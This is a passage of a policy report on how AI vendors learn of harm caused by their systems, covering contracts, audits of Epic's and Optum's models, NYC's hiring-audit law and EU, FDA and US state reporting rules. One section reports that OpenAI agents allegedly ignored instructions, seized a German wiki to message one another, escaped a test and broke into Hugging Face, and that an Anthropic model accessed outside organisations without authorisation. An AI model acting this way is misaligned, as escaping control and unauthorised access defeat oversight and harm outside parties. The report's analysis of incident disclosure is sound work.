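Governments buy enough software to ask for better terms. The European Union's model clauses for public purchases of AI, updated in March 2025, are optional for public bodies and come in a full version for high-risk systems and a lighter one for others. The full version places most duties on the supplier, which must ensure the system keeps logs, correct it if it does not meet the agreed requirements, and submit to audits.

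The vendor must also help the public body explain individual decisions to the people they affect. This duty can incidentally alert the vendor to harm. If a city uses a tool to rank applicants for housing and a family asks why it came last, the city can require the vendor to help explain the result. Someone at the vendor then has to look at the case and may notice that the tool counted the family's income twice.

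American federal rules focus more on monitoring by the buyer. In April 2025, the White House budget office told agencies to write contracts that let them keep checking how an AI system performs and that bar vendors from training commercial models on non-public government data without consent. In December 2025, it added requirements for language models, including a way for users to send feedback about outputs that violate the office's principles of truthfulness and ideological neutrality. This gives users a route to the vendor, but most of those users are government employees, and a benefit can be wrongly refused without any untruthful or partisan output.

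Such rules may also be slow to change standard contract terms. Carahsoft, a reseller to the government, has published Anthropic's terms for federal buyers. They require notice of a compromised account or an attack, in the same words as the ordinary commercial terms. An agency that wants to exchange reports of harm has to add its own clause.

### Why customers want secrecy, and why a duty is hard to enforce

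Customers have good reasons to want confidentiality. A report about a misread scan may contain a patient's diagnosis, and a report about a job applicant's faulty score may reveal how the employer chooses staff. A bank that describes in detail how its fraud detection failed could help other fraudsters. Anything a customer writes down may also become evidence in a lawsuit against it. Some secrecy helps reporting, because people admit mistakes more readily when they trust the recipient not to publish them. For this reason, American law protects certain reports to patient safety organisations from use in court. The old health-record contracts were a problem because they protected the vendor's reputation without benefiting patients.

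A contract could protect these interests and still require customers to report harm. The vendor would then need to find out when a customer had failed to report, and the customer is usually its only source. If a report costs an employer $5,000 in staff time and legal advice, and the penalty for not reporting is $100,000, reporting is cheaper only if the vendor has more than a 5 percent chance of discovering the failure. If the chance is 0.5 percent, the expected penalty is $500, and an employer that considers only money will not report.

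Raising the penalty for failing to report harm would not help much, because a vendor rarely wants to punish a paying customer. If customers must report harm only once they are aware of it, they also have a reason not to look for it. An employer, for example, can avoid having to report a disparity by never comparing its selection rates for men and women.

A vendor can more easily check whether a customer has met a duty to hand over records that the customer already keeps. For example, a contract might require an employer to report every three months how many applicants appealed and how many decisions it reversed, even if both numbers are zero. A missing report would be obvious, and an inspector could check a suspicious zero against the employer's correspondence.

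## What audits tell the vendor

A contract can require an employer to send its vendor figures on appeals and rejections, but someone still has to work out whether those figures show a fault. An *audit* is a systematic check of an AI system against a standard, such as its error rate or the gap between its results for men and women. Auditors look at many cases together, so they can find harm that no single applicant or patient could notice. Whether the vendor learns of that harm depends largely on who ordered the audit.

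### Who orders the audit and who gets the result

| Who orders it | Data the auditor usually has | Who gets the result | What the vendor learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor | Test data, and records that customers agree to share | The vendor, which decides what to publish | Average performance, but little about customers that shared nothing |
| Customer | Its own cases and their outcomes | The customer | Whatever the customer passes on |
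| Regulator | What it can demand or find in public | The regulator, and often the public | The findings, if the regulator tested the tool and not just the paperwork |
| Independent researchers | What a customer lets them use, or what they can observe from outside | Readers of a journal | The published result, often years after the events |

Customers have the best data but little reason to share what they find, and the standard contracts described earlier don't require them to send the vendor the audits they conduct.

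Many customers never audit the AI tools they use. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) notes that American health systems commonly adopt sepsis prediction tools without testing them on their own patients. Government agencies can be lax too. New York's State Comptroller audited the use of AI at four state agencies and found "no inventory, limited training, and inadequate safeguards", according to BABL AI's *DiNapoli Audit Warns of Gaps in AI Oversight*.

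### Why outcomes stay with the customer

To show that a prediction was wrong, an auditor needs both the prediction and a record of what happened afterwards. Epic Systems, an American company that sells electronic health records, also supplies a model that predicts *sepsis*, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The model gives each patient a new score every 15 minutes. The hospital's records contain the blood tests, prescriptions and diagnoses that later show whether the patient had sepsis, and privacy rules limit who may copy them. When Wong and colleagues tested the model at four health systems, each site's data was analysed separately, and the sites shared no patient data, even with one another.

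Sometimes the outcome does not exist, as with rejected job applicants. A bank likewise never learns whether a borrower it turned away would have repaid the loan.

A vendor can get more data by combining records from many customers, but the average may then hide a fault at one of them. Suppose each of the 50 employers in the worked example screens 100 men and 100 women. At 49 of them, the tool passes 30 men and 30 women. At the fiftieth, an unusual job description leads the tool to mark down applicants with career breaks, and it passes 30 men but only 10 women. Women's selection rate there is a third of men's. Across all 50 employers, however, the tool passes 30 percent of men (1,500 of 5,000) and 29.6 percent of women (1,480 of 5,000). The pooled rate for women is almost 99 percent of the rate for men, so the tool looks fair.

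Testing each employer separately would expose the problem, but small employers may have too few applicants for a reliable result. If ten women apply and three are selected, selecting one more or one fewer changes their selection rate by a third.

### Epic's sepsis model

Epic released the first version of its sepsis model in 2018. By 2021, 170 customers representing hundreds of hospitals were using it. Epic reported an *area under the curve* (AUC) of 0.76 to 0.83 in its documents. The AUC is the probability that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who develops the condition than to a randomly chosen patient who doesn't. Random guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect model gives 1.

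In 2021, Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and colleagues at the University of Michigan published what they described as the first independent test of Epic's sepsis prediction model. They examined 38,455 stays by 27,697 adults in the university's hospitals between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 stays, and the model's AUC was only 0.63. Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients* reported that the hospitals' alert threshold was within the range Epic suggested. At that threshold, the model raised alerts in 6,971 stays, or 18 percent, and missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases. About 12 percent of its alerts were correct, so staff would have had to check eight patients to find one with sepsis. The model did flag 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time.

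Epic's and Michigan's figures differed mainly because they measured different things. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Singh explains that Epic identified sepsis from billing codes and treated it as starting when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. A model tested this way can score well by flagging patients whose doctors already suspect sepsis. The Michigan researchers used a definition closer to the one American health authorities use and left out scores that came after a clinician had acted. Singh said that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that its definition of sepsis was imprecise and not the one that matters to patients.

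Epic disputed the study, replying that the researchers had chosen a low threshold, suitable for a rapid-response team that wants to check many patients, and had ignored the tuning that hospitals should do first (quoted in Jercich, *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*). This reasonably answers the complaint about false alarms, but it doesn't explain the low AUC, which summarises performance across all thresholds.

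### What Epic changed, and what later audits found

Epic released a second version in 2022 that used an international consensus definition of sepsis. STAT (2022) reported that Epic now advised hospitals to train the model on their own data before use. These changes addressed two of the main criticisms, but it is unclear how much the criticism influenced them. Epic told Becker's Hospital Review (*Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*) that it had begun work on the new model in February 2021, four months before the Michigan study appeared, and that the purpose was to improve the software. STAT, which had done its own investigation of the model, presented the overhaul as following that scrutiny.

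Wong and colleagues tested the new version on data from 227,091 hospital visits, all after each health system had begun using it. They also ran the original model in the background. The original's AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 across sites, and the new version did better at every site. The following results use the alert threshold that would catch 60 percent of sepsis cases at each health system.

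| Health system | AUC of the new version | Alert threshold (score from 0 to 100) | Share of flagged visits with sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13 percent |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26 percent |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 37 | 25 percent |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20 percent |

If Michigan used Emory's threshold of 37, it would catch fewer than 60 percent of its cases. Epic's own tests at three other sites had given AUCs of 0.83 to 0.86, which predicted the average fairly well but not the differences between hospitals. The original model's AUC varied even more in outside tests, from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*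 describes a study of more than 800,000 patient encounters at nine hospitals, in which the original model did worse where more patients had sepsis, cancer or several illnesses at once.

An average can also mislead within a single health system. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) tested the second version at Mass General Brigham, a group of nine hospitals, without showing the scores to clinicians. Across 198,494 visits, the AUC was 0.89 under the sepsis definition the hospitals had used to train the model. But about two-thirds of those visits were emergency department visits that ended without admission, and very few of those patients had sepsis. For patients admitted through the emergency department, who made up most of the sepsis cases, the AUC was 0.75.

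Epic was in touch with at least one of these research teams. Wong and colleagues cite a February 2025 video meeting at which two Epic employees gave them the company's own test results. Neither study describes Epic changing the product in response, but both appeared only in 2026. Local training may also reduce what Epic learns, because a hospital that corrects a weakness this way has no need to report it. Mass General Brigham, for example, trained its copy on about 250,000 past encounters.

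Customers can keep using a faulty model after the vendor has released a corrected version. In August 2025, about three years after releasing an updated version of its model, Epic said that 95 health organisations used the new version for live predictions and that more than 100 still used the original.

### Racial bias in Optum's risk score

An earlier audit had more influence on what researchers and vendors look for. Optum, part of the American company UnitedHealth Group, sells Impact Pro, software that helps hospitals choose patients for programmes offering extra nursing and doctors' appointments. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues studied the software's scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. They had the scores, the data used to calculate them and the patients' later health records.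 They also knew what Optum had trained the algorithm to predict, which outside researchers seldom know.

The hospital automatically considered patients for enrolment if their risk score was above the 97th percentile. At that score, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. Obermeyer and colleagues simulated a fairer selection by replacing healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it, until the two groups were equally sick at the margin. This raised the Black share of selected patients from 17.7 to 46.5 percent.

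The algorithm predicted how much a patient's care would cost in the following year, without using race, and was about equally accurate for Black and White patients. But care for Black patients cost an average of $1,801 a year less than care for White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues attribute this to barriers such as poverty and transport, and to how Black patients and the health system deal with each other. Low spending therefore made some very sick people look healthy. As with Epic's billing codes, a vendor that checked its predictions only against the data it had chosen to predict would have found little wrong.

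Doctors made the final decision on enrolment, but they corrected only a small part of the bias. Black patients made up 19.2 percent of those enrolled. If doctors had chosen at random among patients with similar scores, the figure would have been 18.3 percent. An algorithm trained to predict illness could have raised it to nearly 27 percent by choosing the sickest patients at each level of the original score. Several AI vendors' usage policies require human review, and this result is some evidence against relying on it to catch a model's mistakes.

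Obermeyer and colleagues had no contact with Optum until they had finished their analysis. Optum then repeated it on its own records of 3,695,943 insured patients and got the same result. By one measure, Black patients in that dataset had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The researchers and the company retrained the model to predict a combination of health and cost, which cut the excess by 84 percent, to 7,758 conditions. The researchers continued to work with the company without pay, aiming to include the improvement in a future version.

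Optum was less agreeable in public. In a news report preserved by the AI Incident Database, it thanked the researchers but called their conclusion "misleading", saying hospitals were supposed to consider other information too, especially a doctor's judgement. On 25 October 2019, New York's health and financial regulators told UnitedHealth to show that the algorithm was not discriminatory or stop using it. According to the Star Tribune's *Regulators probe racial bias with UnitedHealth algorithm* (2019), the company replied that its cost model was "highly predictive of cost, which is what it was designed to do".

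### Why Optum's audit led to a correction

Obermeyer and colleagues told Optum what was causing the bias, and Optum could check this without the hospital's records because its own data covered both illness and spending. The correction was fairly simple, since it changed only what the model predicted. The Michigan result was easier for Epic to resist because it came from one health system and depended on a disputed definition of sepsis, and Epic could blame the hospital's settings for some of the false alarms. An audit that identifies a cause the vendor can test is probably much more likely to lead to a repair than one that reports only a bad score.

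The difference between the two companies' responses is smaller than it first appears. The 84 percent reduction came from an experiment, and the accounts from 2019 describe a plan to add the correction to the product but don't show that hospitals received it. Epic disputed its critics' findings but released a better model, and outside researchers have confirmed the improvement.

Publishing an audit can also alert vendors that were not audited themselves. Obermeyer and colleagues pointed out that predicting cost was standard practice across the industry. Milliman, which sells other risk scores, discussed the findings of their *Science* study and tested its own models for racial bias (Milliman, 2020). If the hospital had sent its findings privately to Optum, other vendors would have had no reason to test their models.

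### New York City's audit law

Hospitals and researchers carried out the audits described so far voluntarily, but New York City's Local Law 144 requires audits of certain hiring tools. The city passed the law in 2021 and began enforcing it on 5 July 2023. An employer or employment agency that uses an *automated employment decision tool* must have an independent auditor test the tool for bias each year, publish a summary of the results, and tell applicants that it uses the tool. The vendor has no such duty, but it can commission an audit and give the results to its customers.

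The main measure is the *impact ratio*:

impact ratio = selection rate for a group ÷ selection rate for the most-selected group

Suppose 1,000 men and 800 women apply, and the tool passes 300 of the men and 192 of the women. The selection rates are 30 percent and 24 percent, so the impact ratio for women is 0.24 ÷ 0.30 = 0.8, the threshold in the federal four-fifths rule. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio and does not require an employer to stop using a tool with a low one.

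For tools that produce scores, the city's rules replace the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the overall median. This measure can miss a disparity at the employer's cut-off. Suppose half the men and half the women score above a median of 50, but 20 percent of men and only 10 percent of women reach the cut-off of 70. The impact ratio would be 1, even though women are half as likely as men to reach the cut-off.

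The required tests cover sex, race and ethnicity, but not age or disability. They also don't check whether the people the tool rejected could have done the job. In the worked example, if the fault affected all groups equally, the 400 wrongful rejections would not change the impact ratio.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the rules let auditors decide how to access the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Auditors may leave out some historical data, such as a particular period, as long as the published results disclose this. They may also pool data from several employers, which can hide one employer's bad result. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) examined audits carried out under the law while developing software to automate them. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, they list the reliability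 of the data and the range of demographic groups among the problems that still need attention.

### How many employers complied

Few employers appear to have published anything. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 students check the websites of 391 employers, where they found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. The other employers may not have broken the law. Some may not have used such a tool, and the law covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human decisions, which leaves employers considerable room to decide that theirs is exempt. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", because an outsider can't tell a violation from an exemption. Nearly all the impact ratios in the published audits were above 0.8. The tools may have been fair, but employers with bad results also had a reason to conclude that the law didn't apply to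 them.

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, did not resolve this uncertainty. In December 2025, an audit by the State Comptroller called the department's enforcement "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the audit criticised how the department handled complaints and found its compliance reviews inaccurate. The Comptroller's staff looked at 32 companies and found 17 possible violations, while the department had found one, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). The Comptroller's announcement, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), says the department had particular trouble when employers neither disclosed their use of AI nor posted an audit. In those cases, applicants often don't know the tool is being used.

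Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the department agreed to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations. Better enforcement would produce more published audits, but neither the Comptroller's audit nor *Null Compliance* was designed to measure whether the law had made any hiring tool fairer.

The law could still help vendors indirectly. Employers do not have to send their audits to the vendor, but they must publish summaries, and a vendor could compare the summaries from all its customers to find the one where its tool behaves differently. This would work only if each employer published its own figures and most employers complied. A vendor with 50 customers would have about two summaries to compare at the publication rate Wright and colleagues found.

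## Legal duties to report harm

The law may require an employer to report a wrongful rejection even if its contract doesn't. The European Union's AI Act sets out the most complete reporting process, in which the customer (the "deployer", in the Act's terms) tells the vendor (the "provider"), and the vendor tells a public authority. The customer's duty doesn't apply until December 2027, so no one knows yet how well it works. But American hospitals have had a similar duty for medical devices since the early 1990s.

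### What counts as a serious incident

Suppose a CV-screening tool marks down women with career breaks. The employer has to report this as a *serious incident* only if it fits the Act's definition. Article 3 defines the term as an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to one of four results: death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Discrimination against job applicants would come under fundamental rights.

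The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) gives an example of a fundamental-rights breach in which a recruitment system excludes candidates because of ethnicity or gender. But the Commission wants authorities to receive only reports that need their attention, so it would count only breaches that interfere significantly with people's rights "on a large scale".

An employer may be unable to judge the scale of the harm. In the worked example, the tool wrongly rejected 400 people, but only eight at each of 50 employers. If every employer decided that eight cases were too few to report, the vendor would never learn that there were 400.

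The fault in that example might not qualify anyway. A parser that drops jobs from two-column CVs has clearly malfunctioned, and the Commission lists misclassification among its examples of malfunctions. But if the parser treats all groups alike, the rejected applicants have probably not suffered any of the four results. The law would then not require anyone to tell the vendor about the fault, even though the vendor could repair it more easily than most biases.

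The draft covers indirect harm, such as when a doctor relies on a wrong analysis of a scan and then gives the wrong treatment. It excludes harm that results from "unexpected errors by the system-users". As the Horizon tickets showed, people who have not found the cause of a problem often blame the user, and this exclusion would let them close the matter without reporting it.

*AI incident notification in the EU AI Act* criticises the Act for being vague about when an incident is serious. The Commission was supposed to issue clarifying guidance by August 2025, but according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, it had still not published a final version by mid-2026.

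### What the employer must tell the vendor

Article 26 of the Act requires customers to monitor a high-risk system according to the vendor's instructions and, where relevant, to send the vendor information about the system's performance. A customer that identifies a serious incident must immediately tell the vendor, and then the importer or distributor and the authorities. *AI Incident Reporting Starts Below The Serious Incident Line* (Hennis, 2026) explains that the vendor is told first because it can investigate the system. The Commission's draft interprets "immediately" as within 24 hours. If the vendor doesn't answer within another 24 hours, the customer takes over the vendor's duty to report.

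This is much more than the AI vendors' standard contracts require. The penalties are also larger, with fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (for small companies, whichever is lower). In the earlier example, an employer with a 0.5 percent chance of being caught would ignore a $100,000 penalty. The same chance of a €15 million fine has an expected cost of €75,000, which is ample reason to file a report that costs a few thousand. Actual fines would probably be far below the maximum, but a law can still deter companies from staying silent, which a supplier's contract seldom can.

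Article 26 also requires a customer to tell the vendor or distributor and the authorities without undue delay if it has reason to think that a system may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights even when used as instructed. This threshold is lower than the one for serious incidents, so vendors could get earlier warnings. However, the customer must also stop using the system. An employer with 2,000 applications waiting, for example, would have a strong reason to dismiss a shortage of women on its shortlist as a coincidence.

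Customers that control the system's automatic logs must keep them for at least six months. These logs would help with complaints that arrive after a model developer has deleted its own records, which it keeps for 30 days.

### What the vendor must do

Article 72 requires the vendor of a high-risk system to collect and analyse data, from customers or other sources, on how the system performs for as long as it is in use. This is called *post-market monitoring*, and the vendor has to do it even if no one has complained. For example, the vendor could ask all 50 employers for their selection rates every three months and might find a bias that none of them had noticed.

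It is unclear whether vendors will ask for such figures. The original Act required the Commission to write a binding template for monitoring plans. To give vendors more flexibility, a 2026 amendment, published in the EU's legal database EUR-Lex, replaced this with guidance and a voluntary template, due by 2 September 2027. A vendor might use that flexibility to count support tickets and outages, and would then learn little about rejected applicants.

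The original Act gave vendors of high-risk systems limited permission to use sensitive data, such as ethnicity or health, to find and correct bias, and the amendment extended this permission to customers. This partly addresses the problem, described earlier, that vendors may have no legal right to use such data. But a company relying on the permission cannot share the data with other parties. An employer could compare selection rates by ethnicity and presumably tell the vendor the result, but it could not send the vendor the applicants' records.

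Once a vendor learns of a serious incident, it must report to the authority of the country where the incident happened. The European Commission's *Article 73* reproduces the current deadlines. Suppose that on 1 March 2028 an employer in Lyon identifies large-scale discrimination by its screening tool:

| Date | What must have happened |
|---|---|
| 2 March | The employer has told the vendor, if the draft's 24-hour limit survives |
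| 3 March | The vendor has reported, if this is a "widespread infringement" |
| 11 March | The vendor would have reported by now if someone had died |
| 16 March | The vendor has reported in any other case |
| Seven days after the report arrives | The authority has taken appropriate measures |

These dates count from the employer's discovery. The Act refers to when the vendor "or, where applicable, the deployer" becomes aware, so the vendor's deadlines might run from the day the vendor itself finds out. The two-day limit for widespread infringements could easily apply to hiring software, because the term includes the same unlawful practice by one company in at least three member states at once.

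The vendor must then investigate, assess the risk and correct the fault. It must inform the authorities before it changes the system in a way that could hide the cause. This would discourage undisclosed updates that make complaints hard to reproduce. A vendor that finds its system breaks the Act must also tell its customers, so the other 49 employers should hear about the problem.

A model's developer may not learn about harm reported under Article 73 of the EU AI Act. If one company built both the model and, say, a hiring tool that uses it, that company reports to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI. If a software vendor built the tool on another company's model, the vendor normally reports to a national authority, and Article 73 doesn't require it to tell the developer. An amended Article 25 requires a written agreement between the two,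 but its purpose is to get the vendor the information and help it needs from the developer. They could also agree to share reports of harm with each other.

### Which duties apply in December 2026

The EU postponed many of its rules for high-risk systems in July 2026 because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The amendment leaves the reporting rules in an odd position:

| Duty | Who has it | Position in December 2026 |
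|---|---|---|
| Monitor the system and inform the vendor (Article 26) | Customers | Postponed to 2 December 2027 for hiring, credit and other listed uses, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products |
| Post-market monitoring and incident reports (Articles 72 and 73) | Vendors of high-risk systems | Formally in application since 2 August 2026, but the rules that define "high-risk" are postponed |
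| Incident reports on general-purpose models (Article 55) | Developers of the most capable models | In application since August 2025, and enforceable since August 2026 |

Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for high-risk AI systems* gives 2 August 2026 as the date when Articles 72 and 73 became applicable. The amendment postpones only parts of Chapter III, and these articles are in Chapter IX. But Chapter III also contains the rules that decide which systems are high-risk, so a vendor of hiring software could argue that it has no high-risk system to report on yet. Hennis treats all these duties as not yet applicable.

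Many hiring tools may be exempt from the duties even after December 2027. The Act will cover a system already on sale by then only if its design changes significantly afterwards. According to the amendment's explanatory notes, a vendor can also keep selling new copies of the same system. A vendor that leaves an old tool unchanged would therefore avoid the reporting rules, as would its customers, while one that redesigned its tool to remove a bias might become subject to them. The exemption spares vendors from redoing work on products they have already sold, but it excludes the tools that people have been using longest from the rules. Public authorities and their suppliers have to comply by August 2030 in any case.

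### Separate rules for general-purpose models

Article 55 requires developers of general-purpose models with *systemic risk*, a category for the most capable models, to keep records of serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found that, as of July 2025, only the EU and China had reporting mandates for such systems.

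OpenAI and other developers have signed the EU's Code of Practice, which companies can voluntarily use to show that they comply with the EU's rules. It sets deadlines of two to 15 days for a first report, depending on the harm. Developers should also look for incidents in sources such as news reports and research, and tell users and the companies that build on their models how to report incidents to the developer. This part of the European rules comes closest to getting model developers reports from their customers' customers.

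A vendor can easily meet this requirement in a minimal way. OpenAI's *Submit an EU AI Act inquiry* form is for requests for model documentation and complaints about copyright. OpenAI directs people with a security issue or incident to a separate process for reporting vulnerabilities. A hiring-software company that traced a bias to OpenAI's model would find no obvious place to report it on the AI Act form, though it could use OpenAI's ordinary support or feedback channels.

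The definition of a serious incident is less certain for models than for hiring tools. The Commission acknowledges that Article 3 defines the term only for AI *systems*, meaning complete products and not the models inside them. For models, the Commission relies on the Code and separate guidelines. The first well-known report to the Commission under this regime showed how much this leaves open to interpretation.

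### OpenAI's report on a German wiki

According to The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026), thousands of OpenAI's agents allegedly ignored instructions and took control of a German website in May 2026. The agents used the site, a disused wiki, to leave messages for one another. Reuters revealed the episode in early September and reported that OpenAI officials had known about it for weeks. OpenAI confirmed the story on 5 September and said that its disclosure practices "need to expand for this new phase of model capabilities".

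Two days later, the Commission's spokesperson Thomas Regnier confirmed that OpenAI had sent an incident report. He would not say when, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, so outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI reported without undue delay or only after the press found out. The Commission also did not say which article the report came under, according to *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026). It was probably Article 55, the duty that covers OpenAI as a model developer.

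Hennis argues that OpenAI may not have been required to file the report. Nobody died, no critical infrastructure stopped working, and no published account describes a breach of fundamental rights. Messages on a disused wiki are hard to describe as serious harm to property. This seems right on the public facts, though the Commission has seen more of the evidence and has not given its view. OpenAI also had reasons to report the incident even if it fell below the threshold. Its silence had just become a scandal, and under the Code a report is not an admission of wrongdoing.

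OpenAI's handling of other incidents does not make the reporting threshold clearer. In July, its models escaped from a test and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) says that OpenAI disclosed this to the AI Office, and concludes that the incident was reportable but that similar ones in future might not be. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* later reported that OpenAI had filed no formal report on another incident, known as RubyGems, although the AI Office knew of it and was in contact with the company. It also said that the law does not make clear how severe an incident must be to require a report.

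The AI Office has since sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal requests for information, after finding the documents they had volunteered insufficient, according to a Euronews report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). The requests concern the Hugging Face break-in and an Anthropic model's unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these events. At the end of November, *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) still described companies as deciding how, when and what to report.

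In these cases, the developers' own agents or models caused the trouble, and the developers held the records. The dispute was about what they had to report. When a customer's use causes the harm, the same unclear reporting threshold applies, but the developer first has to find out about it.

### How American hospitals report faulty devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires hospitals to tell manufacturers about certain harms from medical devices. If medical staff learn something that reasonably suggests a device caused or contributed to a death, the hospital must report it to both the FDA and the manufacturer within ten working days. For a serious injury, the hospital must report to the manufacturer, or to the FDA if it doesn't know who made the device. The manufacturer must investigate and report to the FDA, normally within 30 days, or within five working days if urgent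 action is needed to protect the public. The FDA publishes the reports in a database called MAUDE.

These rules avoid some of the weaknesses in the European draft. The hospital needs only a reasonable suspicion that the device contributed, and user error counts as a possible contribution. If a nurse gives the wrong dose because a screen is confusing, the nurse's mistake does not excuse the hospital from reporting. One death is enough to require a report, so the hospital does not have to know whether the same thing has happened elsewhere.

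Congress introduced the duty in 1990 after evidence showed that voluntary reporting had failed. The General Accounting Office, which audits the American government for Congress, estimated in *Early Warning of Problems Is Hampered by Severe Underreporting* (1986) that less than 1 percent of device problems in hospitals reached the FDA.

Making reports compulsory did not end under-reporting. In 2016, the FDA described inspections of 17 hospitals, chosen because of earlier signs of trouble with particular surgical devices. Some had failed to send required reports of deaths or serious injuries, and the FDA concluded that staff often didn't know the rules or hadn't been trained to follow them. These hospitals were not a random sample, so the inspections can't show how common such failures were. But the failures happened 25 years after Congress created the duty, in organisations with lawyers and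 clinically trained staff, and involved devices that people could see.

Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, searched the MAUDE database for reports on AI devices that the FDA had cleared between 2010 and 2023. They found fewer than 1,000 reports for more than 800 devices. Nearly all the reports concerned a handful of products, so most devices had none. Many reports also lacked basic information about the event. The devices without reports may have been safe, hospitals may hardly have used them, or staff may not have recognised the devices' mistakes. MAUDE cannot be used to tell which explanation is right, because it does not record how often a device is used.

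Babic and colleagues also argue that the reporting form suits machines that break. An AI model can become less accurate because a hospital starts treating patients who differ from those in the model's training data. The model doesn't malfunction on any particular day, so staff have no event to report.

Some hospital AI falls outside the reporting system for medical devices. The 21st Century Cures Act removed certain software that supports doctors' decisions from the legal definition of a medical device. Hospitals have used Epic's sepsis model, for example, without FDA clearance.

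Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires vendors of AI medical devices to report only breaches of fundamental rights under the Act, because Europe's medical-device laws already cover deaths and injuries. A vendor may therefore report a diagnostic tool's failure to detect a tumour under one law and its worse performance for a particular ethnic group under another, even if the same fault caused both.

### Colorado and California

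Few American state rules would lead an employer to tell its software vendor about harm. Colorado's 2024 AI law, which covered important decisions about matters such as jobs, loans and housing, came close. In its original form, a customer that discovered its system had discriminated had to tell the state's attorney general within 90 days. A vendor that discovered discrimination, or received a credible report of it from a customer, had 90 days to tell the attorney general and all its known customers.

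The second duty would have helped in the worked example, because one employer's credible report could have led the vendor to warn the other 49. But the law required the employer to report only to the attorney general, so the warning would not have gone out unless the employer or the attorney general also chose to tell the vendor. Colorado's lawmakers postponed the law in 2025 and then began rewriting it, so the 2024 text is a better guide to how such a duty can be designed than to what companies must do today.

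California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026, requires developers of the most powerful models to report a *critical safety incident* to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Critical safety incidents include a loss of control over a model that results in death or injury, and harm from a *catastrophic risk*. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

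Employers have no duties under SB 53, and unfair rejections, however many, would meet that definition only if the losses reached $1 billion in one incident. The law requires the Office of Emergency Services to accept reports from the public, but those reports would go to the state, not the developer. The law is aimed at dangers that a developer is likely to notice itself, so it helps little when the developer depends on a customer for the information.

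### When nobody recognises the harm

All the incident-reporting duties described here begin when somebody knows or suspects that something has gone wrong. Such a duty can work well when the harm is obvious and the person who sees it can connect it to the product. A hospital whose infusion pump delivers ten times the right dose will probably notice the harm and trace it to the pump within hours. The duty can also help where people know about a fault but prefer to keep quiet. Fujitsu's staff had identified some of Horizon's errors, and a legal duty to report them to an outside authority would have given sub-postmasters a better chance of hearing about them.

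An employer using a biased tool may honestly find no evidence of bias to report. Suppose 50 employers each use a tool to screen 100 men and 100 women, and at each employer it passes 30 men and 24 women. Even if the tool were fair, chance would produce a gap at least that large at a given employer about a third of the time.

Across all 50 employers, the tool passes 1,500 of 5,000 men and 1,200 of 5,000 women. Chance would almost never produce that gap. But only the vendor can combine the figures, and under Article 26's incident rule it receives them only if an employer has already recognised an incident. Higher fines would not change this, because the employers have broken no rule. Pooling the data here reveals a fault that all the employers share, but in the earlier audit example it hid a fault at one employer, so a vendor would need to look at both the separate and the combined results.

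A hospital can be in the same position as the employer. Sepsis kills many patients no matter how good the software is, so if a model gives a patient a low score and the patient dies, staff may see only a death from sepsis. They have no information that "reasonably suggests" the model contributed unless someone reviews the score and asks whether a higher one would have changed the treatment.

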